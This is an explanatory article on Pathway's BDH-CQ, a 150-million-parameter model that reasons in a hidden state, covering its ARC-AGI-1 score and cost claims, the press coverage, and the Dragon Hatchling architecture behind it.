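# BDH-CQ, Pathway's 150-million-parameter model that reasons without writing out its steps

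## What Pathway announced, and the ideas needed to follow it

In August 2026, the AI company Pathway announced BDH-CQ, an AI model that solves visual puzzles. It has 150 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), far fewer than most current reasoning models. Before answering, most reasoning models generate text, often at length, that works through the problem. BDH-CQ instead repeatedly revises its hidden state, an array of numbers that stays inside the model, and turns only the final result into an answer. Researchers call this latent reasoning.

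*BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 10 August 2026) reports that the model solved 29.5% of the 400 public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles, at a calculated cost of $0.0007 per task. Seven of the paper's nine authors work at Pathway. The other two, at Bielik AI and New York University, tested the finished system from outside the company.

A press release followed on 11 August. In it Pathway (2026) set the model beside GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, run at its low reasoning setting. Luna (Low) scored 34.2%, and by Pathway's calculation each task cost about 11 times as much. (On an earlier web page Pathway had put the ratio at 57, without counting a price cut that OpenAI made on 30 July.)

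In the release, Pathway's chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, argued that reasoning is expensive today because current models write out every step as text, and that this cost is "imposed by architecture, not by any law of intelligence". Architecture here means the design of a model's computation, as distinct from its size or training data. If writing out the steps is only a feature of one design, another design could reason without it and avoid that expense.

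Pathway (2026) put this more strongly in a funding announcement of the same day than on its web page. The announcement declared that the constraint on AI was the architecture and that "brute-force scaling" had hit a wall. On the web page, Pathway calls architecture "another important lever" beside model size, data and computing power, and concedes that BDH-CQ is specialised for visual puzzles while the commercial models on the same chart are general-purpose. A single result from a small, specialised model is much more relevant to the milder claim than to the stronger one.

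The press mostly reported the ratio, and some headlines were vague or misleading about which OpenAI model it referred to. TechRadar's *Tiny 150M AI model runs 11X cheaper than ChatGPT* named Luna (Low) only in the text. The page title of Rzeczpospolita's *Więcej inteligencji za mniej. Polacy stworzyli model, która może zmienić wyścig AI* (2026) said the Polish model was 11 times cheaper than "GPT". The headline of Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* called Luna "a leading OpenAI model", though the article itself describes it as entry-level. Analytics India Magazine's *Pathway Claims 11x Lower AI Reasoning Costs With 150M-Parameter Model* (2026) was more careful and presented the figure as Pathway's claim. Among researchers, *BDH-CQ* (2026) was the number one paper of the day on Hugging Face, a site where people share models and papers.

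The slip matters because ChatGPT is a product, and OpenAI offers models of several sizes, each of which can reason for more or less time. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, lists the 30 July version of Luna at 90.7% in its *Results* table. The 34.2% in Pathway's comparison is Luna's score when it reasons very little. So the claim is about the cheap end of the market, where buyers accept a low score for a low price.

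### Pathway

Stamirowska, Claire Nouet, Jan Chorowski and Adrian Kosowski founded Pathway in 2020 (Laoun, 2024, *Polish-founded startup Pathway secures $10M led by TQ Ventures*). Stamirowska is a complexity scientist. Chorowski, the chief technology officer, came from Google Brain, and Kosowski, the chief scientific officer, is a computer scientist. Pathway first sold software that fed live data from more than 300 kinds of source into its customers' AI systems. Indian Startup News listed NATO and the French postal service La Poste among those customers. Since 2024, Pathway has worked mainly as a research laboratory, or "neolab", according to Warsaw Business Journal's *Polish AI company challenging OpenAI and Anthropic*.

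Pathway announced the score and new funding together on 11 August. The funding valued the company at $500 million and brought its total seed funding to $30 million. XYZ's *Pathway wants to rewrite the economics of AI* gives the new funding as $20 million. The investors include TQ Ventures, Id4 Ventures, Kadmos Capital and the investment arm of Wilson Sonsini, a law firm that says it also advised Pathway on the round (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). Łukasz Kaiser, a co-author of the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design Pathway hopes to replace, advises the company on its research plans. The press release also lists him as having replicated the score.

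Pathway's business ambitions go beyond puzzles. Głowacka (2026), in *Spółka polskich naukowców wyceniona na 500 mln USD*, describes its aim as cheaper language models that might one day displace those now in use. In *What Comes After Transformers?* (Lorica, 2026), Stamirowska discussed models that learn from experience and agents that work on long tasks. Pathway offers BDH-CQ as evidence that its architecture can achieve these goals.

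### Parameters, tokens and the price of written reasoning

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Its parameters are the numbers it multiplies and adds with. Training starts them at useless values and adjusts them, over many examples, towards values that give the right outputs. After training, they normally stay fixed. A model's size usually means its number of parameters. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion, 2,700 times as many as BDH-CQ. Other things being equal, a model with fewer parameters does less arithmetic each time it runs, so it costs less to use.

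Language models read and write text in tokens, fragments of about four characters on average. A model writes one token at a time, computing each from all the text so far and adding it to the end. Companies that sell access to such models charge by the token.

Nearly all of the well-known ones are Transformers. The central mechanism of a Transformer is attention: in processing a token, the model compares it with the tokens before it and draws information from those that turn out to be relevant. That is how it can settle, to borrow an example from Live Science, whether "bark" has to do with a dog or a tree. Earlier designs tended to lose the beginning of a long text by the time they reached the end. A Transformer keeps a stored record of every token, so nothing drops out, but the record grows with the text and each new token means more comparisons. The first token has nothing before it, the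 second has one token to look back at, the third has two, and for a text of *n* tokens the comparisons add up to

0 + 1 + 2 + … + (*n* − 1) = *n*(*n* − 1)/2.

A thousand tokens need about half a million comparisons and two thousand need about two million. Doubling the length quadruples this part of the work. The rest of the arithmetic, the part that runs each token through the model's parameters, grows only in step with the length. (Live Science at one point calls the growth exponential, which is too strong.)

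A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out, in tokens, before its answer. A Transformer does a fixed number of computation steps for each token it produces, and a hard problem may need more. Writing out intermediate results helps because the model can do more computation before it answers, reading back earlier results and building on them. Developers first prompted models to do this, and later used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers to train models to write much longer chains, in which a model may check its own work and change its approach.

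The cost of reasoning can vary enormously, even for the same puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens on one ARC-AGI-1 task, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, used 138,000. At the same price per token, Deep Think's reasoning would have cost about 1,400 times as much.

Engdahl and colleagues say chain-of-thought reasoning is wasteful because, at every step, the model must reduce its hidden state to one token from a fixed vocabulary and then read that token back in before continuing. A model that reasons in its hidden state avoids this conversion. Each revision of the state still requires another pass of arithmetic, but it doesn't add to a growing text that the model must store and reread.

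### The benchmark

François Chollet, a longtime critic of tests that reward stored knowledge, published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus in 2019. ARC Prize, the nonprofit he later co-founded, now calls it ARC-AGI-1. He wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns a new skill, so each task has its own rule, which nobody should be able to prepare for. A task gives at least two demonstrations, and usually about three, each consisting of an input grid and its correct output grid. It also gives at least one further input, the query, for which the solver must produce the output. Grids are at most 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours. The tasks require no language or facts about the world, only notions that small children already have, such as what an object is or how to count a few of them.

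Engdahl and colleagues illustrate the format with task 0520fde7. geometor's *005 • History* reproduces the task's grids in full. Below, B is a blue cell, R is a red cell, a dot is an empty cell, and the bar is a grey column.

```
                   Input            Output

Demonstration 1    B . . | . B .    . . .
                   . B . | B B B    . R .
                   B . . | . . .    . . .

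Demonstration 2    B B . | . B .    . R .
                   . . B | B B B    . . R
                   B B . | . B .    . R .

Demonstration 3    . . B | . . .    . . .
                   B B . | B . B    R . .
                   . B B | B . B    . . R

Query              B . B | B . B
                   . B . | B . B      ?
                   B . B | . B .
```

The grey column divides each input into two panels of three cells by three. A cell in the output is red if the cells in that position are blue in both panels. The first demonstration alone would also fit a simpler rule, "colour the middle cell", but the second does not fit it. In the query, only the top-left and top-right cells are blue in both panels, so the correct output has red in those two cells and is otherwise empty.

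Most people see this quickly, but it is less obvious to a machine because nothing in the grids indicates that the grey column is a divider, that the panels should be aligned, or that red means "both". Geometor's page also includes a language model's written attempt at the task from December 2024. The model examined the cells next to the grey column, revised its theory several times over several pages, and wrote that it was "very confident" in a rule that does not reproduce the first demonstration. Models have improved a great deal since, but the attempt gives a fair idea of what a chain of thought looks like and how long one can run on a puzzle of 21 cells.

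An answer counts only if the grid's size and every cell are correct. Guessing is therefore unlikely to work, since there are a billion ways to fill even a three-by-three grid with ten colours. The benchmark allows two attempts at each query, and pass@2 is the share of tasks solved when a correct answer on either attempt counts. BDH-CQ solved 97 of the 400 tasks with its first answer and 118 when its second also counted, which gives the headline score of 29.5%.

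A system's score depends on which tasks it faces as well as how many tries it gets. The public tasks, which anyone can study online, consist of a training set that includes 0520fde7 and the 400 evaluation tasks on which Pathway reported its score. For its verified leaderboard, ARC Prize uses a semi-private set. It does not publish these tasks, but it must send them to the companies whose models it tests, under agreements that they will not retain the data. It shares a third, private set, used for competitions, with almost no one. According to ARC Prize's testing policy, the public tasks of ARC-AGI-1 are somewhat easier than the semi-private ones. Pathway's 29.5% comes from the public set and the verified scores of commercial models come from the semi-private set, so the scores are not strictly comparable.

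ARC Prize says in its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* that intelligence includes solving problems with few resources, so it plots each score against the cost per task. The cost-accuracy frontier consists of the systems that no other system on the chart equals or outscores at the same cost or less. Pathway claims a record on this frontier. No system on the chart in early August matched BDH-CQ's 29.5% at $0.0007 per task or less. Pathway had to extend the cost axis to the left to plot its result.

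BDH-CQ's score on ARC-AGI-1 is not a record. Progress on the benchmark was slow at first. Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), noted that scores took four years to rise from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o. Then in December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons in long chains of thought, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with far more computing power. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 98.5% in June 2026, two months before Pathway's announcement, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 97.5% for another Anthropic model in July. Two people who tried the benchmark's original private tasks scored 97% and 98%.

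No model has since scored above 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, though GPT-6.2, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2 had all matched that score by late November 2026. By then the best general models had also nearly solved the two successor benchmarks, with GPT-6.2 scoring 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 100% on ARC-AGI-3. Of the models with an ARC-AGI-1 score that ARC Prize lists from June to November, only NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL scored below 30%, at 22.7%. TechRadar put the price of a score of 97 or 98% in August at around $0.50 to $0.60 per task, enough to pay for more than 700 tasks on BDH-CQ.

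## The Dragon Hatchling architecture beneath the model

Pathway built BDH-CQ on BDH, a language model architecture it had published in September 2025 in *The Dragon Hatchling* (Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues, 2025). The paper's five authors, three of whom are founders of Pathway, wanted a model that performs like a Transformer but can also be described the way neuroscientists describe a brain, as many simple cells that each react only to their neighbours. They also hoped it would cope better with reasoning that runs longer than anything in its training, although their experiments did not measure this. BDH-CQ inherits BDH's central mechanism, a memory that changes as the model reads. Engdahl and colleagues added a second state in which the model works out its answer.

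### Neurons and synapses

In its basic form, BDH is a graph, a set of points, called neurons, joined by links. Each neuron holds a number, its current activity, which is zero when the neuron is silent. Training fixes the strengths of some links, and these strengths are the model's parameters. Other links, called synapses, have strengths that start at zero and change with each token the model reads. Kosowski and colleagues write σ(*i*, *j*) for the strength of the synapse from neuron *i* to neuron *j*.

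An active neuron *i* sends neuron *j* its activity multiplied by the strength of the synapse between them, σ(*i*, *j*). The Dragon Hatchling paper compares this to a step in logic: *i* is true, *i* implies *j*, therefore *j* is true. In BDH, both the belief in *i* and the strength of the implication are matters of degree. The synapses change by Hebbian learning, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb and often summed up as "neurons that fire together wire together". When *i* is active just before *j*, σ(*i*, *j*) grows by the product of the two activities. If *i* has activity 0.5 and *j* has 0.8, the synapse gains 0.4. The next time *i* reaches 0.5, it sends *j* an extra 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

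For each token, the model repeats a cycle of four rounds, typically eight times. In the first round, activity flows across the synapses. In the second, the synapses strengthen by the Hebbian rule, while older strengths fade. In the last two, activity flows across the fixed links. Some of these links excite the receiving neuron and others inhibit it, and the neuron becomes active only if the excitation exceeds the inhibition.

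The brain analogy applies to only part of how the model learns. Hebbian learning accounts for its short-term memory of the text it is processing. CodeSOTA's *Dragon Hatchling, trained in Polish* (2026) points out that the fixed links come from ordinary training by backpropagation, which is also used to train Transformers.

### The version that runs on GPUs

GPUs, the chips that run nearly all large models, are fast at multiplying big tables of numbers but slow at following individual links. A BDH model with 32,768 neurons has over a billion possible pairs of them. Kosowski and colleagues therefore used a restricted version, BDH-GPU, for their experiments. They found it 100 to 100,000 times more efficient to train and analyse than versions they could train only on ordinary processors.

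The authors describe the difference as one between wires and radio. In the graph, a neuron sends its signal along particular links. In BDH-GPU, the model compresses the activity of all *n* neurons into a much shorter list of *d* numbers and broadcasts that list to every neuron, and each neuron responds to it in its own way. For each token and each layer (one pass through the cycle), the model makes three updates:

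```
ρₜ,ₗ := ( ρₜ₋₁,ₗ + LN(E yₜ,ₗ₋₁) xₜ,ₗᵀ ) U

xₜ,ₗ := xₜ,ₗ₋₁ + ( D_x LN(E yₜ,ₗ₋₁) )⁺

yₜ,ₗ := ( D_y LN(ρₜ₋₁,ₗ xₜ,ₗ) )⁺ ⊙ xₜ,ₗ
```

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *t*, *l* | The token's position in the text, and the layer |
| *x*, *y* | The neurons' activities: two lists of *n* numbers, none of them negative |
| *ρ* | The memory: a table of *d* rows and *n* columns, one for each layer, with every entry zero at the start |
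| *E* | The encoder: *d* × *n* parameters that compress *n* activities into *d* numbers |
| *D_x*, *D_y* | The decoders: *n* × *d* parameters each, which expand *d* numbers back into *n* |
| LN | Layer normalisation: subtract the mean of a list from each number in it, then divide by the standard deviation |
|⁺ | Replace every negative number with zero |
| ⊙ | Multiply two lists entry by entry |
| ᵀ | Turn a column into a row; a column of *d* numbers times a row of *n* numbers is a *d* × *n* table of all their products |
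| *U* | An *n* × *n* matrix that fades or rotates older memories, which gives the model a sense of how long ago it stored them |

The model computes these lines out of order, starting with the second. It compresses *y* from the layer below, expands the result with *D_x*, sets the negative numbers to zero and adds what remains to *x*. In the third line, it uses *x* to look something up in the memory, expands the result with *D_y* and multiplies by *x*, so a neuron that is zero in *x* is also zero in *y*. The first line writes to the memory, pairing the compressed *y* with *x*. The lookup uses *ρ* as the previous token left it, so a token's lookup never includes its own entry. In the lowest layer, a learned list of *d* numbers for the incoming token replaces LN(*E y*). The top layer's output gives the scores for the next token.

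The table *ρ* stores the synaptic state σ in compressed form. If one ignores normalisation, *ρ* equals *E*σ, and BDH-GPU is an exact special case of the graph version. The model never computes σ, but a researcher can reconstruct it afterwards.

Nearly all the parameters are in *E*, *D_x* and *D_y*, which all layers share, so a model has about 3*nd* of them. With *n* = 32,768 and *d* = 256, that makes 25 million. To build a larger model, one increases only the number of neurons, *n*. The paper's largest model, with 800 million parameters, has 1,048,576 neurons and the same *d* of 256.

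### Linear attention as a memory

The way BDH-GPU writes to *ρ* and reads from it is a form of linear attention, which stores associations by adding them together in one table. A small example shows how this works. Suppose a model has to remember that blue turns into red and green turns into yellow. Let the keys, under which it files the two facts, be (1, 0) for blue and (0, 1) for green. Let the values, which it wants back later, be (3, 1) for red and (1, 2) for yellow. The numbers are arbitrary. To store a pair, the model multiplies the value, as a column, by the key, as a row:

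```
blue → red        | 3 |              | 3  0 |
                  | 1 | × | 1  0 | = | 1  0 |

green → yellow    | 1 |              | 0  1 |
                  | 2 | × | 0  1 | = | 0  2 |

memory (sum)                         | 3  1 |
                                     | 1  2 |
```

To find out what blue turns into, it multiplies the memory by the key for blue:

```
| 3  1 |   | 1 |   | 3×1 + 1×0 |   | 3 |
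| 1  2 | × | 0 | = | 1×1 + 2×0 | = | 1 |   = red
```

The answer is exact because the two keys do not overlap. A lookup returns the sum of all the stored values, each multiplied by the overlap between its key and the key being looked up. The overlap is the sum of the products of the two keys' matching entries. Blue's overlap is 1 with itself and 0 with green, so looking up blue returns red with no yellow mixed in. BDH-GPU uses *x* as the key for both storage and lookup, and LN(*E y*) as the value.

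Now add a third fact, that grey turns into pink, with the key (0.6, 0.8) and the value (2, 4). The memory becomes

```
| 4.2  2.6 |
| 3.4  5.2 |
```

and the lookup for blue returns (4.2, 3.4), which is red plus six tenths of pink. Keys of two numbers have room for only two directions at right angles, so a third key has to overlap with at least one of the others. The table is no bigger than before, but its answers are less accurate.

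A Transformer avoids this because it stores each past token's key and value separately, in a growing record called a KV cache. It also applies softmax, which exponentiates the overlaps and rescales them so that the best match counts for much more than the others.

### What a fixed size costs

BDH's memory is fixed in size but large. The 25-million-parameter BDH model in the paper has eight layers, each with its own table of 32,768 × 256 numbers, for a total of 67 million. The GPT-2-style Transformer that Kosowski and colleagues compared it with has nine layers of width 480, so its cache stores 2 × 9 × 480 = 8,640 numbers per token. The cache would need almost 7,800 tokens to grow as large as BDH's memory, so BDH uses less memory than the Transformer only on texts longer than that.

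This memory can tell apart an estimated maximum of roughly *n* facts in a layer with *n* neurons if the keys are nearly unrelated to one another. If the keys may be related, it has been shown only to handle about √*n* facts, and even then not for every possible input. For *n* = 32,768, the estimates range from a couple of hundred facts (√*n* is about 181) to tens of thousands, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The model can save room by storing unimportant tokens only faintly, and it has to let old entries fade because they would otherwise build up into noise.

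Measurements on other models with linear attention show that the loss can be serious. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) reports four needle-in-a-haystack tests, in which a model has to retrieve a fact hidden in a text of about 2,000 tokens. On the first two, a model with softmax attention scored 100 throughout, and two linear designs, KDA and GDN, scored 81 or more. On the third, softmax attention scored between 69 and 99, KDA between 5 and 97, and GDN between 12 and 95. On the fourth, KDA fell as low as 2 and GDN as low as 3, while softmax attention never fell below 89. One modified run of KDA scored 85 to 100 on the third test, so some of the shortfall may come from training rather than the size of the memory.

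BDH was not one of these three models, and its memory is much larger. According to *SparseGDN* (2026), GDN in the Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters uses keys of 128 numbers and keeps 32 tables of 128 × 128 in a layer, about half a million numbers. BDH's keys are thousands of numbers long, and a layer of its 25-million-parameter model holds sixteen times as many numbers. Long keys overlap less, so this is a reasonable answer to the problem of overlapping keys. But Kosowski and colleagues did not report a recall test of this kind, so the benefit is only inferred from the design. The essay *Debunking claims about subquadratic attention* gives a reason for caution. It says that every form of attention its author knows of that is meant to need less computation than the ordinary kind either reduces it only by a constant factor in practice or does worse on tests of ability.

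### Sparse activity and single synapses

In most Transformers, nearly all the numbers in the hidden state are non-zero, and they can be positive or negative. In BDH-GPU, the activities in *x* and *y* can't be negative, and most of those in *y* are zero, with about 5% of the neurons typically active at once. This sparsity emerged even though training didn't use the usual penalty that pushes activities towards zero.

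The number of active neurons also depends on how predictable the text is. In one experiment, a small model received 13 fixed letters followed by a random eight-letter word, repeated eight times. In the second layer, between 4.0% and 7.5% of the neurons were active while the model was memorising the word, and about 2.5% once it was only repeating it. Having fewer active neurons doesn't yet reduce the computation needed to run the model, because the simple published implementation still multiplies the zeros from inactive neurons.

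Because activity is sparse and a synapse strengthens only when the neurons at both ends are active, any one synapse changes rarely, and researchers can look for what makes it change. Kosowski and colleagues tried this on a model with 49,152 neurons, trained on European Parliament transcripts to translate between English and Spanish, French and Portuguese. They reconstructed σ for a quarter of the neurons in one layer, about 150 million possible synapses, and searched it for entries that distinguish sentences about a given concept from other sentences. One synapse strengthened after currency names and another after country names. The currency synapse responded to both "British Pound" in English and "livre sterling" in French.

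With so many synapses, a search will find some that fit the search sentences by chance, so the researchers tested the currency synapse on new sentences. They had ChatGPT write 50 sentences about European currencies and 50 about European politics that mention no currency. In a random pair with one sentence from each group, the currency sentence gives the higher value about 95% of the time. This is good evidence that the synapse tracks the concept, but it doesn't show that the model uses the synapse when it translates, because the researchers did not alter it to see whether the translation changed. CodeSOTA raises a similar concern and notes that the paper doesn't compare its approach with methods for finding concepts inside Transformers. The two named synapses are also a small fraction of the 150 million.

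The Dragon Hatchling paper also describes joining two models, which is easy when a model is essentially a long row of neurons. The researchers trained a 19-million-parameter model on English and Spanish, made two copies, and trained one further on French and the other on Portuguese. They then put the two sets of neurons side by side in one 38-million-parameter model, without further training. The combined model translated into English from all three other languages nearly as well as the specialist models did. When translating from English, it mixed the languages up, producing "C'está uma declaração clare" in one attempt at French. A little training on all the language pairs restored its proficiency.

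### The language experiments

The main evidence that BDH can compete with Transformers is a comparison at six sizes: 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 million parameters. Kosowski and colleagues trained each model on 380 megabytes of European Parliament transcripts, in English with Polish and English with Czech. The models processed single bytes instead of the usual tokens, and each was trained on 1.2 billion bytes, about three passes through the data. They compared BDH with a Transformer modelled on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with a cache of the last 4,096 positions carried over from one stretch of text to the next. They tuned the Transformer's dropout, a training setting, separately at each size.

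They measured loss, which is low when a model gives a high probability to the byte that actually comes next, and reported the results only as a graph. A modified version, BDH-GPU′, matched the Transformer at every size. It adds gates that control what enters the memory, and it combines predictions from all the layers. They say more loosely that the plain version, whose equations appear above, "generally compares favorably" with the Transformer. They also report that BDH tends to learn more from each token of data.

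This result is respectable for a new architecture, but limited. GPT-2's design was six years old at the time, and the tests used only one kind of text. CodeSOTA also notes that a low loss doesn't guarantee that a model can answer questions or follow instructions. The models had the same number of parameters, but BDH had a larger memory. At 25 million parameters, its memory held about 67 million numbers, compared with 35 million in the Transformer's carried cache. At 800 million parameters, it held 2.1 billion compared with 350 million, and a memory six times as large may well have helped.

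People outside Pathway have since worked with the published code and equations. A programmer released a Rust version, *burn_dragon_hatchling* (2025), within weeks of the paper. On the Hugging Face page for *The Dragon Hatchling*, a user reported adapting BDH to images. CodeSOTA trained a BDH model with 25.3 million parameters on 100 million bytes of Polish, and it writes grammatically plausible Polish. Its loss fell from 5.6, about the level of guessing evenly among the 256 possible bytes, to 1.41, which corresponds to giving the correct byte a probability of about 24% on average. Without a Transformer trained on the same text for comparison, it is unclear whether 1.41 is a good result.

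An outside study on Hugging Face, *BDH vs Linear-Attention Baselines*, did include competitors: a GPT-style Transformer and three designs with memories of fixed size. It trained all five on the same number of tokens. These are the lowest losses on the first of the two GPUs it used:

| Model | 25M parameters | 50M | 100M |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDH | 2.60 | 2.61 | 2.74 |
| GPT-XL (Transformer) | 3.24 | 3.25 | 3.28 |
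| Mamba-2 | 3.24 | 3.24 | 3.24 |
| DeltaNet | 3.39 | 3.37 | 3.46 |
| GLA | 3.40 | 3.38 | 3.46 |

BDH's loss is lower than the other models' in every comparison, by at least 0.5. This appears to be a stronger result than Pathway's own, which is a reason to distrust it. Loss should fall as models grow, but BDH's rises from 2.60 to 2.74 and the others' barely changes, so the study doesn't reproduce the scaling it set out to test. The most likely explanation is too little training. If the study used single bytes, as the original did, even 2.60 is poor, because Kosowski and colleagues put the loss of a model that predicts each letter only from the one before it at 2.4. At 25 million parameters, BDH's loss also differed by 0.19 between the two GPUs. The study also gets the title of the original paper wrong. At most, it suggests that BDH learns quickly at the start of training, which fits Kosowski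 and colleagues' remark about learning more from each token.

### Sudoku

On 17 March, after the language experiments and before BDH-CQ, Pathway (2026) announced that a BDH model had solved 97.4% of Sudoku Extreme, a collection of about 250,000 very hard Sudokus. It listed three language models, OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, at 0%. Stamirowska made the same comparison in TechRadar's *What Sudoku reveals about the limits of LLMs* and argued that Transformers cannot reason under constraints of this kind.

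Pathway disclosed very little about how it got the number, which it attributes to internal data. The model gave one answer per puzzle, without a chain of thought or backtracking (undoing earlier steps to try something else). Pathway also put the cost at a tenth of the language models', but showed no calculation. The announcement omits the model's size, its training data, how the model differs from the BDH of 2025, and whether Pathway trained it on some of the same 250,000 puzzles. Without that information, an outsider can't check the result or tell how impressive it is.

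The zeros are weak evidence for a different reason. They come from a 2025 study by Sapient Intelligence, not Pathway, and the three models date from early 2025, so they were already more than a year old. They are also general-purpose models that had to work through the puzzles in text. A network that has practised on thousands of Sudokus should beat a chatbot that has not, whatever their architectures. The language models also could not use a program to solve the puzzles. Pathway notes that a language model may try to write one, but dismisses this as escaping the game instead of understanding it. That distinction is fair if the question is what a network can do internally, but it matters less to someone who wants a solved Sudoku, since a conventional program can solve all of these puzzles. The collection's creators used such a program to measure difficulty, by counting how often it had to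 backtrack.

A better comparison would be with other small networks trained on the same puzzles. *Small Models Solve Hard Puzzles* describes the Tiny Recursive Model, which learned Sudoku Extreme with 5 million parameters and, like BDH-CQ, improves its answer over repeated passes through a hidden state. The Sudoku version is a plain neural network, but the versions for mazes and ARC puzzles are Transformers with 7 million parameters. That counts against Stamirowska's broader claim, because a small, specialised Transformer can evidently learn this sort of puzzle if it can revise its answer. A high Sudoku score also can't be credited to BDH until Pathway shows what a different network achieves with the same training and the same number of passes.

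## How BDH-CQ solves a puzzle

BDH-CQ works on a puzzle in two phases. It first reads the demonstrations one after another and stores what it takes from them in a recurrent memory, *S*. It then works on the query in a second state, the latent workspace *H*, which it revises repeatedly before converting it into a grid. Engdahl and colleagues summarise the process in four equations:

```
Sₜ    =  U_θ(Sₜ₋₁, Dₜ)     t = 1, …, K        (1)  read a demonstration

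H₀    =  E_θ(x*, S_K)                         (2)  set up the workspace

Hᵣ₊₁  =  F_θ(Hᵣ, S_K)      r = 0, …, R − 1    (3)  revise the workspace

ŷ     =  G_θ(H_R)                             (4)  decode the answer
```

*Dₜ* is the *t*-th of *K* demonstrations, *x\** is the query's input grid and *ŷ* is the model's answer. *U*, *E*, *F* and *G* are functions, and *θ* stands for the model's parameters. (The letters *U* and *E* have nothing to do with the *U* and *E* in the BDH-GPU equations.)

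The equations show the order of events and what information is available at each stage. Pathway keeps secret what the four functions compute, so anything below about the contents of *S* and *H* for a particular puzzle is an illustration.

### Reading the demonstrations

Equation 1 runs once for each demonstration. Task 0520fde7, the puzzle with the grey column, has three, so the model's memory goes from its starting state *S*₀ to *S*₁, *S*₂ and *S*₃. The model reads the demonstrations' elements in sequence and can use what it stored from earlier grids when it reads later ones. It does not compress the demonstrations into a single summary vector.

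To picture such a memory, suppose that *S* were only a tally. Each position in the three-by-three panels is blue in both panels, in the left one only, in the right one only, or in neither. The tally counts how often each case goes with a red cell in the output and how often with an empty one:

| Memory | Blue in both | Left only | Right only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *S*₁ | 1 red | 2 empty | 3 empty | 3 empty |
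| *S*₂ | 4 red | 4 empty | 5 empty | 5 empty |
| *S*₃ | 6 red | 7 empty | 7 empty | 7 empty |

After 27 cells there are no exceptions, so the table amounts to the rule. But the tally presupposes everything that makes the puzzle hard for a machine, such as the idea of laying one panel over the other. BDH-CQ has to learn that in training. Its actual memory is an array of numbers, and an individual number doesn't have to mean anything as clear as "left only".

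The tally grows by addition, *Sₜ* = *Sₜ*₋₁ + *U*(*Dₜ*). Engdahl and colleagues mention this as a special case of equation 1 and identify it with linear attention, the additive memory that BDH uses. In this case the order of the demonstrations makes no difference, because a sum is the same in any order. In the general equation, *U* also receives the old memory, so what the model writes about the second demonstration can depend on what it stored from the first. In 0520fde7, a general update could record the idea "colour the middle cell" after the first demonstration and erase it after the second. It is unknown whether BDH-CQ does anything like this.

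*S* stays the same size however many demonstrations there are. *Pathway’s brain-inspired architecture development on Amazon SageMaker HyperPod*, an AWS article co-written by a Pathway employee and staff of Amazon's cloud business, presents this as an advantage over Transformers. On ARC puzzles it may well be no advantage. If each cell counts as one token, the three demonstrations and the query of 0520fde7 come to 111 tokens. A puzzle with three demonstrations and every grid at the maximum size comes to 6,300. Even the smallest BDH model of 2025 had a memory as large as a Transformer's record of almost 7,800 tokens. If BDH-CQ has similar proportions, a Transformer of its size would need less memory for most of these puzzles, and a fixed memory would save space only on much longer inputs.

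### Revising the workspace

Once the model has read the demonstrations, it combines the query with the finished memory to produce the first version of the workspace, *H*₀ (equation 2). Engdahl and colleagues describe the workspace as "structured" and made up of several vectors (lists of numbers), but they don't say what the vectors correspond to. One vector for each cell of the grid would be a natural choice, but that is a guess.

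Equation 3 then produces *H*₁ from *H*₀, *H*₂ from *H*₁, and so on up to *H_R*, using the same function *F* and the same parameters each time. *F* can read the memory at each revision but does not change it. In the equations for BDH-CQ, the rules are complete before work on the query begins, and only the workspace changes after that. This differs from how Pathway's *The Post-Transformer era starts here* describes BDH in general, as a model that "rewrites its own reasoning rules as it thinks".

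For 0520fde7, a first revision of the workspace could line up the query's two panels, and a second could compare each position with the tally and colour it accordingly. This computation is short, so the puzzle is a poor example of why a model would need to revise its workspace many times.

Suppose instead that the rule is to extend a red cell to the right edge of the grid, and that *F*'s only operation is to colour an empty cell red if the cell to its left is red.

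```
H₀    R . . . . .
H₁    R R . . . .
H₂    R R R . . .
H₃    R R R R . .
H₄    R R R R R .
H₅    R R R R R R
```

Five passes finish the row, and a sixth would change nothing. A row of 30 cells would need 29 passes but no more parameters, because each pass uses the same function. A small model can therefore carry out a long computation. The number of passes matters because a model that stopped at *H*₃ would give the wrong answer even if it had the right rule.

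Pathway has not published *R*, the number of loops the model runs. Live Science reports that this number is set in advance, but Engdahl and colleagues neither confirm this nor mention any way for the model to detect that it has finished. They do let the user choose between levels of effort. Live Science also suggests that 200 loops would need no more memory or computing power than 20. That is plausible for memory, but ten times as many loops take ten times as much arithmetic.

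Nobody yet knows what happens inside *H* in the meantime. According to AWS, groups of neurons in BDH-CQ can represent different candidate solutions at the same time, so the model explores several in parallel. Engdahl and colleagues cite theoretical work according to which this is possible in principle, but they examined only the model's output grids in their experiments. Nobody has shown that BDH-CQ compares "colour the middle cell" with "colour the overlap" while solving a puzzle.

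In Equation 4, *G* turns the last version of the workspace, *H_R*, into a grid. *G* has no direct access to the query or the memory, so *H_R* must contain everything needed to produce the answer, including the output grid's size, which can differ from the input's. In 0520fde7, for example, the input is seven cells wide and the output is three.

### Learning without changing the parameters

The parameters, *θ*, appear in all four equations and keep their values from the end of training while BDH-CQ reads the demonstrations, works on the query and answers. When Pathway says the model learns from examples, it means that the demonstrations change the numbers in *S*. Similarly, a computer program's code stays the same from one run to the next, while the values of its variables depend on the input.

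Researchers call this in-context learning, and ordinary language models do it too. A language model shown three examples of an invented spelling rule will often apply the rule to a fourth word, with no change to its parameters. Engdahl and colleagues say that combining in-context learning with reasoning in a hidden state is new.

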